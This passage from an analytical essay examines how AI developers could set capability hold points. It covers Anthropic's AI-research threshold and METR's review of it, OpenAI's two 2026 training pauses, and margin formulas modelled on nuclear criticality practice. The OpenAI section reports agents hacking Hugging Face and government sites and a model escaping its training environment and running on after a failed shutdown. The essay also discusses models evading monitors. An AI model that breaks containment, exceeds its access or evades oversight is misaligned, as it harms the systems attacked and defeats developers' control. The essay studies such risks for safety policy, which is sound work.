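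The speed of automated research depends heavily on the work that AI doesn't accelerate. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and the rest stays at its current speed, research goes 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the speed-up would be only 5. If AI does 95% of the work ten times faster, the speed-up is 6.9. People who think choosing experiments, or waiting for them to run, will remain slow therefore expect a much smaller speed-up than people who think AI will soon take over nearly everything. One such bottleneck already exists at Anthropic, where staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

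METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's present pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, a range wide enough to matter for a hold. A danger point one year away at the historical rate would arrive in about nine months at 1.3 times that rate and in four months at 3 times.

### How widely expert opinion varies

In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey is old for this field. Its question was about the eventual outcome, so the result doesn't show at what capability level respondents expect danger to begin.

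People with similar estimates can also want very different policies. Scher and colleagues say a 10% chance of extinction would justify a global halt. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, yet he runs a company that builds frontier models. They disagree less about the size of the risk than about whether careful development can reduce it.

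Forecasts of automated research vary as well. In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates ranged from 2028 to 2033. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

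The forecasters' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. METR's estimate was the biggest single influence on their forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, all the forecasts will be too early.

These forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In 2025, many experts doubted that human-level AI would arrive early, but in early 2026 they suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They raised the figure to about 75% in July. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, their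 most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at less than 4%.

Employees of the leading companies are worried too. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories, warns that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. But signing was voluntary, so the total doesn't measure how many of their colleagues disagree. The signatories asked the American government to support work on tools for slowing development but didn't name a level at which to stop.

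### Why the average misleads

Averaging can work well for estimates of the same quantity, but each proposed hold point belongs to a different plan for what to do next. On an invented scale, suppose the institute would stop at 140, and Carlsmith would stop at 160 because the useful range runs from 155 to 170. The average, 150, is ten points too high if the institute is right, and if Carlsmith is right, it leaves developers to spend the pause with models that are too weak to help much.

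*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as calling the whole idea of estimating the probability of risk from human-level AI "not meaningful". An average of published estimates leaves out people who, like them, refuse to give a number for this reason, so it probably makes experts look more worried than they are.

Compromises between policies have the same problem. A government might let companies keep training more capable models but stop them from releasing any. In the institute's view, this still allows someone to build the dangerous model, while in Kapoor and Narayanan's view, it keeps useful tools from defenders. A better approach is to weigh each threat model by its probability and by how bad it would be to be wrong about it.

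Disagreement about the threat model can also stop countries from holding back together. Carlsmith imagines two countries, each of which puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Each has a reason to rush if the other rushes, but may prefer to go slowly if the other does. A government that doesn't believe the risk is real may rush whatever its rival does, though it might still join a halt for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment or a destabilised military balance.

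LawAI, a legal research group, recommends measures that work across a broad range of scenarios. Transparency and outside auditing are good candidates, since Kapoor and Narayanan report that people on both sides already support them. Such measures would make it easier to verify that AI is being held below a chosen point, but they don't determine where that point should be.

### What would change people's minds

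The table gives observations that ought to move each side, judging by the arguments it relies on.

| View | Would favour a higher hold point, or none | Would favour a lower hold point or stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI Futures Project | Alignment methods keep working for years as models improve, and researchers correctly predict new abilities | A model at about today's level does damage that nobody can reverse |
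| Amodei, Kaplan | AI does more of the research, but progress stops accelerating | Models choose research directions better than good researchers do |
| Carlsmith | Monitors reliably catch models trained to hide sabotage | Models evade monitors without being told to, or speed up capability research much more than safety research |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Attacks do less damage even as capable models become freely available | Defenders with the same models as the attackers still can't contain the damage |

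Evidence about both research and monitoring would bear on Pachocki's position. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the companies' AI agents, and how the companies allocate their computing power. These figures are directly relevant to the research and oversight threat models. They provide little evidence about whether hospitals are repairing their software, so testing Narayanan and Kapoor's view also requires evidence from outside the labs.

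Carlsmith suggests that people who reject restraint because they find the risk far-fetched ask themselves what they would think of restraint if they came to believe in the risk, and what would convince them. It would help if they named evidence short of a catastrophe, because the clearest evidence against relying on defences would be an attack that the defenders failed to contain. A hold that began after such an attack would be too late to prevent it.

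## Two cases from 2026: Anthropic's AI research threshold and OpenAI's training pauses

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide whether its own AI had reached a dangerous level. Anthropic had a written capability threshold for AI research and concluded from forecasts that it had met that threshold. OpenAI stopped training twice, largely because its agents had done things nobody asked them to do, though it had no written threshold for the behaviour that worried it most.

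### From one junior researcher to twice the pace

Anthropic made AI research a threshold in its safety policy in October 2024. A model would reach it by doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or by speeding up AI progress so much that one year brought as much as two average years from 2018 to 2024. In March 2025, Anthropic split the two conditions into separate thresholds.

The current policy keeps both ideas but changes them. The bar is now replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, which is much higher than replacing one junior employee. The pace still has to double, but the baseline is no longer a fixed period. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic now uses both its own fastest progress without much help from AI and the progress it would expect today without such help. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress even further.

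The newer baseline is closer to what people worry about, but it takes more judgement because someone has to estimate how fast Anthropic would have improved in 2026 without Claude. The older baseline is how fast AI improved between 2018 and 2024, which anyone can look up.

### Meeting the threshold by forecast

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to describe its risks to investors. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

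One day earlier, Anthropic had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

These statements are compatible because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic observes *or expects*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress sped up steadily from 1.3 times the baseline a year ago to 1.9 times today, and will reach 2.5 times in another year. The average is 1.6 over the past year and 2.2 over the next, so measurements of finished models would show no doubling, but a forecast for the coming year would. The current model can therefore fall short of doubling the pace of progress even though Anthropic expects its successors to do so.

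Outsiders can't easily assess the forecast, though, because Anthropic didn't name the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on the company's news or policy pages. Companies also have legal reasons to disclose bad news in a prospectus, so the wording may lean towards caution.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and models. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of alignment. The policy has more demanding recommendations for the industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

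### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on this decision comes from METR, which published its assessment five days before the final filing. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models.

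Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. This date matters more for AI research than the public release date, because staff can start using a model to help develop its successor as soon as they have it.

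METR's estimate that the pace of progress had about doubled applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. Most, but not all, of the team supported it. On Anthropic's capability index, METR put growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

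When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the 1.4 estimate is misleading. Anthropic's progress was also rather slow before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

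The unreleased models affected the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Outsiders who follow only public releases could therefore have missed the change in pace.

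METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It was much less sure how much of it came from AI, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about this. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

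### Five measures of a speed-up

Anthropic has published or shared several measures of how much AI is helping, and they give very different numbers.

| Measure | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Informal staff polls, October 2026 | about 12 times | how much faster employees feel they work with the best internal model |
| Code added per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | amount of code, whatever its quality |
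| An estimate based on the code figure | more than 2 times | a researcher's total output, counting only help from coding agents |
| A leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times | acceleration of research, as METR calculated it |
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | how fast finished models improve |

Anthropic says the code figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) derived the third figure by assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and applying standard economic models. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

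The figures get smaller further down the table partly because each includes more of the work that AI doesn't speed up. Anthropic's policy distinguishes doubling researchers' productivity from doubling the pace of progress. The polls and the code count can help spot a change early, but a company that compared either figure directly with a threshold of 2 would have declared the threshold crossed far too soon.

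METR's estimate of 2 doesn't settle the matter either, because METR used a different baseline. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, then without AI the pace would be 1.2. The actual pace is then

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times what Anthropic could expect without AI, which is short of a doubling. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives ratios of about 1.2 and 2.1, so the threshold falls inside the range. The true ratios are probably a little higher, since AI was already giving some help during METR's baseline period.

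People who had seen the private data also disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the line. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2, but in the private version of the same report it said the overall figure was plausibly above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they hadn't. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, read the assessment and the policy and concluded that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

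### What readers can't check

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The missing evidence includes forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic based its decision on five days later. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help show whether the acceleration can continue.

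Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic doesn't want to help other developers go faster, which is a fair reason for the redactions, especially to people who want AI to slow down. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR itself said.

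The situation was worse in February, when Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very low risk of catastrophe from automating research in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. METR found that the summary had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. It also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which was the subject of the November decision.

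METR would probably have rejected the February conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because, after three more months, it had results from its own tests and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The conclusion was probably right, but some of the best evidence for it arrived after the model's release.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused part of its training after some of its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test in July. It did so again in September after an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside service.

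| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI announced it | 18 August | within hours of other disclosures on 25 September |
| What stopped | two weeks of reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release; for longer, the largest planned run | training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Stated reasons | the July attack, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in hacking | the escape on 20 September |
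| Conditions for resuming | better isolation and monitoring, and stronger evidence of alignment | validated fixes and more adversarial testing |
| What followed | OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August | OpenAI abandoned the model involved and planned a fresh run |

Right after the July attack, OpenAI also stopped its frontier models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then reviewed these jobs one by one and isolated the risky ones from the internet and from each other. It also began monitoring all training and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools, which takes roughly a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run with tools.

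The pause was therefore narrower than some headlines suggested, but it disrupted more than two weeks of training. Two days after the announcement, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quoted OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". The large run restarted eight days later. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

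The stricter August rules were in force when the September escape happened, but they worked only in part. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours, nearly three in total, until someone stopped it by hand. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff had another 30 to rule out a false alarm or pause the work, so the run should have been paused within about an hour.

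*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to have to pause again as AI develops. It doesn't seem to have announced when this second pause ended, but it had tested and released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, so at least some evaluation must have resumed by then.

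### The statement of 30 November

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They see keeping people in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. As under Pachocki's common limits, developers would have to meet a safety standard before passing each limit, and the first check would be of how well people can monitor a model.

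Altman and Brockman leave open where the first limit should be and what a developer must do to pass the check. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they say OpenAI's own pause hurt it competitively and argue that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground. The American government offered little help with that problem. In September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", because China wouldn't, according to Curi, Mills and Fried's *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

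Their proposal would replace stops after accidents with stops at agreed points. Starting with monitoring makes sense after September, but a check on monitoring alone would have missed the shutdown failure, because the monitor did raise the alarm.

### What would have located the lines earlier

Anthropic continued developing its models after meeting a written threshold. OpenAI paused training although no written threshold required it to. OpenAI's framework sets levels for hacking but not for escape from oversight, so in September the company could base its decision only on the incident.

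Because Anthropic's threshold relies on a forecast, the company could set it before any known disaster from automated research, but it can also spend months debating whether its models have crossed it. If they had crossed it by 15 July, which METR considers plausible, the decision came 118 days late. At twice the old rate of 13.6 points a year, Anthropic would have gained almost 9 points on its index in that time, slightly more than the Mythos Preview jump.

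Better benchmarks would be of limited help. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate adds about one extra point a month to scores. If a single model's score is uncertain by 3.5 points either way, as with the wider ranges in Epoch AI's public index, the faster growth would take more than three months to stand out. By then, the research behind those models would already be finished, and the scores wouldn't show whether AI or hiring caused the change.

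Two other measures would have been faster. Anthropic could regularly pick some research teams at random to work without the newest model for a few weeks, then compare how much they achieve with the other teams. That would measure AI's contribution directly, although the selected teams would work more slowly. Anthropic could also have given METR its forecasts in August, along with the figure at which it would consider the threshold met. METR could then have checked the decision against a rule made in advance, without publishing anything that helps competitors.

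OpenAI's main gap was in precautions, and it could have adopted several of the missing ones. It says its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July attack. The danger point was therefore lower inside the company than outside it, because researchers ran models with weaker safeguards than customers did. Using the same safeguards in research would have raised the internal danger point without any new discovery.

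According to TechSpot, an OpenAI agent had also got round restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June, but the authorities learned of it only in September. A company that found and investigated such behaviour within days would have had about a month to act on the warning before the July attack.

The failed shutdown was the easiest problem to look for in advance, because a developer can practise stopping a run. By the rule for zero failures, 30 successful drills in a row would give 95% confidence that the shutdown fails less than 10% of the time. That is still poor for a system meant to contain a dangerous model, and showing a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 successful drills in a row. Drills on harmless runs also can't show what happens when a capable model tries to keep the run going.

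## How wide the safety margin would have to be

In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic designed its tests for dangerous abilities to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the level that worried the company, measured in *effective compute*. This is the amount of computing that would have produced an equally good model with unimproved methods, so it rises when a developer finds better methods as well as when it spends more on training. A year later Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety margin because it couldn't justify any precise figure.

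### Margins that companies have used

Anthropic had a practical reason for the factor of six. Companies train models in a few fixed sizes, half-trained models are awkward to test, and a serious test is slow because it usually involves fine-tuning. A developer could therefore pass a threshold before it saw the results. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alarm at one test, and its effective compute has grown fourfold by the next. Training can then continue by a further factor of 1.5 (6/4) while staff finish the new tests.

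How long that lasts depends on the pace of progress. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. More computing contributed a factor of 4.2, better algorithms 2.8, and post-training 3, the last of these an informal guess. At that rate, a factor of six lasts

12 × ln 6 / ln 35 ≈ 6 months,

and the remaining factor of 1.5 lasts about six weeks. The 2024 policy allowed about a month for a full assessment, so the margin was wide enough for its purpose, with a week or two to spare. At twice the pace, the six weeks would shrink to three and the margin would be too small.

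Google DeepMind also chose a factor of six in 2024. Its early-warning tests were meant to flag a model while it was still more than a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from a critical level. But it aimed to test only once per sixfold increase, so in the worst case a model could reach the critical level by the next round of tests.

| Policy | Margin | How often the company tests or reports | Stated reason |
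|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 6 times effective compute | every 4-fold increase, and every 3 months | models may overshoot between tests or while tests run |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times effective compute, or 3 months of fine-tuning | every 6-fold increase, and every 3 months of fine-tuning | to cover the gap between rounds of tests |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | no number | every 4-fold increase, or 6 months of better fine-tuning and elicitation | the science can't yet support a precise buffer |
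| Anthropic, July 2026 | no number | a risk report every 3 to 6 months | nobody can specify the right tests far in advance |

In its 2024 policy, Anthropic replaced its numerical safety margin with a requirement that staff argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. If they couldn't, the company would treat the model as having crossed it. Staff also had to allow for the possibility that someone would steal the model and improve it in the following months. Anthropic doubled the testing interval from three months to six because teams had been rerunning tests when they could have been improving them. The current policy asks for strong arguments about safety and suggests that Anthropic might add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and call for milder precautions.

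In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels, at which it starts assessing and reducing a risk before a model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis of the update. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy for companies behind the frontier, sets its limits on benchmark scores "conservatively" because simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to danger, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to leave a margin for better elicitation, or to treat test results as valid for a limited time.

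A margin against overshoot between tests is useful, but it assumes that the written threshold is in the right place. Anthropic measured its factor of six from a level of concern whose position it took as given. A hold needs a margin in case that position is wrong.

### Deriving a margin

Let *D* be the danger point and *G* the capability hidden at the hold point. *G* covers whatever the tests missed, any growth that continues while the weights stay fixed, and any overshoot by the last model before the hold. If the developer stops at a measured level *h*, the hold is safe as long as

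*h* + *G* < *D*, which is the same as *D* − *G* > *h*.

Nobody knows *D* or *G*, so the developer has to describe each with a best estimate and a standard deviation. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, *D* − *G* is also normal. Its mean is the difference between the two means. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, because subtracting one uncertain number from another makes the result more uncertain. To keep the chance of crossing the danger point at a chosen level, the developer stops at

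*h* = mean(*D*) − mean(*G*) − *z* × √(var(*D*) + var(*G*)),

where *z* is 1.645 for a 5% risk and 0.84 for a 20% risk.

The following numbers are illustrative. Measure capability in months of progress at today's pace, and set the best model anyone has now, released or not, at zero. Suppose the best estimate puts the danger point 24 months ahead with a standard deviation of 12 months, so it has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 12 and 36. Suppose hidden capability is worth 6 months, with a standard deviation of 4. The combined standard deviation is √(144 + 16), or 12.6 months, and for a 5% risk

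*h* = 24 − 6 − (1.645 × 12.6) ≈ −3.

The developer would have to hold about three months behind the present frontier, although the best estimate of the danger point is two years away. If it accepted a 20% risk, it could hold about seven months ahead of the present frontier.

| Accepted risk | Hold point | Safety margin below the estimate of *D* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 months behind the frontier | 35 months |
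| 5% | 3 months behind | 27 months |
| 10% | 2 months ahead | 22 months |
| 20% | 7 months ahead | 17 months |
| 50% | 18 months ahead | 6 months |

Anthropic's old factor of six gave a margin of about six months, which leaves a 50% risk in this example. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because crossing its threshold only required stronger safeguards, and the company may have set the threshold well below the danger point. Still, a buffer designed for the gap between tests is far too small to cover this much uncertainty about *D*.

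The safety margin is measured in months of progress at today's pace. If AI research sped up to twice that pace, developers would use up a 27-month margin in less than 14 calendar months.

### Which uncertainty is worth reducing

Developers put much of their effort into better tests, which reduce the uncertainty in *G*. In the example, removing all of that uncertainty moves the 5% hold up by only about one month, while halving the uncertainty in *D* moves it up by about nine. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so *D*, with a standard deviation of 12, contributes nine times as much variance as *G*, with 4, or 90% of the total.

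The average size of *G* matters more than the uncertainty about it, because each extra month of hidden capability lowers the hold by a month. For hacking, an average of six months may be too low, since the UK's AI Security Institute found that a larger token budget alone was equivalent to about 13 months of progress. If *G* averages 13 months instead of 6, the 5% hold falls to about ten months behind the frontier.

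A better test doesn't recover those months. If testers find three months of ability that they had been missing, the formula's measured hold point can rise by three months. But the measured ability of today's best model rises by three months too, so the developer has no more room than before. Freezing post-training or limiting computing per task creates room because it reduces what a model can actually do during the hold. Good tests are valuable mainly because a developer without them would use too small a value for *G* and stop too late.

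To narrow *D*, researchers would have to find out which abilities each harm requires and how well defenders cope with attackers who have the same tools. Repeating the 2026 laboratory trial of novices with newer models could help answer the first question. Even a partial answer to either could be more useful than a near-perfect test of the model.

### How much risk to accept

The formula turns an accepted risk into a hold point, but somebody has to choose that risk, and companies mostly haven't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every policy scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will tolerate. Many thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Vagueness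 may also protect companies legally, since a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy.

Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one implicitly, through the safeguards it chooses. A hold point does the same, and a little calculus shows what it implies. Let *b* be the benefit of allowing one more month of capability, *L* the total loss if the developer crosses the danger point, and *F*(*h*) the probability that a hold at *h* crosses it. The developer wants to make

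*b* × *h* − *L* × *F*(*h*)

as large as possible. It should keep going while another month brings more benefit than expected loss, and stop where the two are equal:

*b* = *L* × *f*(*h*),

where *f*(*h*) is the probability density, or roughly the chance that the crossing lies within that particular month.

In the example, *f* is about 0.8% at the 5% hold, so choosing that hold implies that a month of extra capability is worth about 0.8% of the total loss. The 20% hold implies about 2.2%. If the loss is human extinction, both are very high values to place on a month of progress. Carlsmith's reply to Bostrom treats a year of delay as worthwhile if it cuts the risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, which implies that a month is worth 0.008% to 0.08% of the loss. Those values put the hold 16 to 26 months behind the frontier, with a risk of crossing well under 1%. The exact figures mean little, because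 they depend on the far tail of an invented curve, and because Carlsmith was weighing a delay to superintelligence rather than the help that better models give to safety researchers. But anyone who calls a 5% risk of extinction cautious should be able to explain why a month of progress is worth so much more than Carlsmith's figures imply.

A higher risk can be reasonable to accept when the harm is smaller. A 0.8% chance of a botnet doing $300 billion in damage amounts to an expected loss of $2.4 billion, and a month of better AI could plausibly be worth more than that to the world. A developer worried about several harms can repeat the calculation for each one and hold at the lowest capability level that results.

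The answer also depends on who weighs the benefit against the loss. Suppose a company counts the whole benefit of another month but only half of the loss, since the rest would fall on other people. The ratio of benefit to loss then doubles from 0.8% to 1.6%. The company would hold about 3.5 months ahead of the frontier instead of 3 months behind it, and the risk would rise from 5% to about 12.5%. This is a good reason to let someone other than the developer choose the accepted risk.

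The rule can mislead a developer more than 18 months ahead of the frontier, where the density falls from its peak of about 3.2% a month. It falls only because the danger point has probably been passed by then, but the developer could conclude that the danger was receding. If a developer somehow knew it was still safe at 18 months, its chance of crossing the danger point in the next month would be about 6%, and that monthly chance would keep rising.

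### When the assumptions fail

The normal distribution gives very large errors almost no probability, but AI forecasters do make them, as the unexpected speed-up at Anthropic in 2026 showed. A distribution with *fat tails* gives such errors more probability. The next table compares the normal curve with a fat-tailed one (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom), adjusted so that both give *D* − *G* a 50% chance of falling between about 9 and 27 months.

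| Accepted risk | Hold with a normal curve | Hold with fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 months ahead | 7 months ahead |
| 5% | 3 months behind | 8 months behind |
| 1% | 11 months behind | 33 months behind |

Two forecasters could agree completely about the middle of the range and still differ by 22 months on where to stop for a 1% risk. No data can show which of them is right, because observing events that rare would take many crossings of the danger point. Fat tails hardly affect the stopping point for someone who accepts a 20% risk.

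The errors in *D* and *G* may also be linked. Experts judge how far off a danger is partly from how models perform in tests. If the tests miss a lot of ability, experts will probably also overestimate how far off the danger is, and both errors push the hold too high. With a correlation of −0.5 between *D* and *G*, the 5% hold drops from three months behind the frontier to nearly six. A positive correlation of the same size would raise it by about as much, but it is harder to think of a reason for one.

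Several dangers make a bigger difference, because the first crossing is likely to come earlier than any particular one. If three independent dangers each look like the example, a hold with a 5% chance of crossing each one has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of crossing at least one. To keep the total chance at 5%, the developer can allow only 1.7% for each danger, which puts the hold nine months behind the frontier. Even accepting a total chance of 20% puts the hold at about today's frontier. With three dangers and fat tails, keeping the total at 5% requires a hold nearly two years behind.

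The dangers are probably correlated, so the right answer is between the results for one danger and for three. On these numbers, though, nearly every version with an accepted risk of 5% or less puts the limit below existing models.

### If the danger point is already behind

A negative answer means that the models people use today already pose more than the accepted risk. In the basic example, there is about an 8% chance that hidden capability has already taken the best model past the danger point, so a developer with a 5% target has missed it before the hold begins.

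This is a real possibility for automated research. A written threshold is supposed to come before the danger point, and Zinner reported that Anthropic has already said it met its own.

Going back three months would mean withdrawing the newest models from customers and from the developer's own researchers, which is possible if the models run only on the developer's computers. Anthropic planned for something similar in its 2023 policy. If a model passed the next danger level during training, the company would immediately lock down access to its weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

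Raising the danger point is usually easier. Adding a month to *D* has the same effect in the formula as taking a month off *h*, so safeguards that add about three months to *D* would make a hold at today's frontier meet the 5% target. In the invented hacking example earlier, the improvement in refusals between two of OpenAI's models added almost that much. Better refusals would help against criminals who use the public model, but the developer would need other measures against a thief with a copy of the weights or a model that works against its own developer.

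Some of the doubt may be impossible to remove in this way. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it has already passed a danger point that its safeguards don't affect, holding at or above the frontier can't bring the total risk below 10%. Another month of capability would add to that risk, and the developer should still refuse it if the added risk outweighs the month's benefit.

### How nuclear engineers set a margin

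For decades, people who store and process uranium and plutonium have worked below a danger point they cannot see. They describe a quantity of material by its multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At *k* = 1, a chain reaction sustains itself and can kill anyone nearby. Engineers calculate *k* with computer programs whose results are slightly off, so they need a limit below 1.

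Dean and Tayloe (2001), in *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, keep the reasons for the margin separate. In simplified form,

limit = 1 + bias − uncertainty in the bias − allowance for extrapolation − administrative margin.

To find the bias, analysts run the program on experiments in which *k* really was 1. Suppose its answers average 0.995. The program reads 0.005 too low, so the limit drops by 0.005. Suppose the uncertainty takes off another 0.010. The administrative margin, which is often 0.05, is there for errors that nobody has identified. The limit is then

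1 − 0.005 − 0.010 − 0.05 = 0.935.

If the material differs from anything in the experiments, analysts subtract more for extrapolation. They don't raise the limit when the program's results tend to be too high, even though that bias would allow a limit above 1 before the other deductions.

The margin formula for AI has counterparts to the first two deductions. The mean of *G* corrects for the known tendency of tests to read low, and the term with *z* covers measured uncertainty. The formula has no counterpart to the administrative margin, but a developer could add one by subtracting a further fixed amount, say six months, for harms and abilities that nobody has listed. The 5% hold would then be nine months behind the frontier. Six months would be arbitrary, but regulators find 0.05 useful even though it is also largely a convention. Keeping the fixed amount separate stops a company from quietly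 reducing its allowance for unknown errors each time its measurements improve.

The nuclear practice of not taking credit for a helpful bias would also carry over well to AI. Benchmarks may exaggerate what models can do against defended targets, but a developer following this practice would not raise its hold point for that reason.

The comparison does not hold for *D*. Nuclear engineers have many experiments at the critical point, because a laboratory can bring material to *k* = 1 under control. As operators add fuel, they detect more neutrons, and from that increase they can estimate the critical amount before they reach it. A common rule is to add no more than half of the remaining amount at a time. AI researchers can do something similar for *G* with password-locked models, whose true ability they know in advance. For *D*, they have no collection of past catastrophes to calibrate against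 and no measurement known to rise as models approach it. That leaves nine tenths of the variance in the example without an equivalent of the nuclear experiments.

### Agreeing on a hold when nobody knows the line

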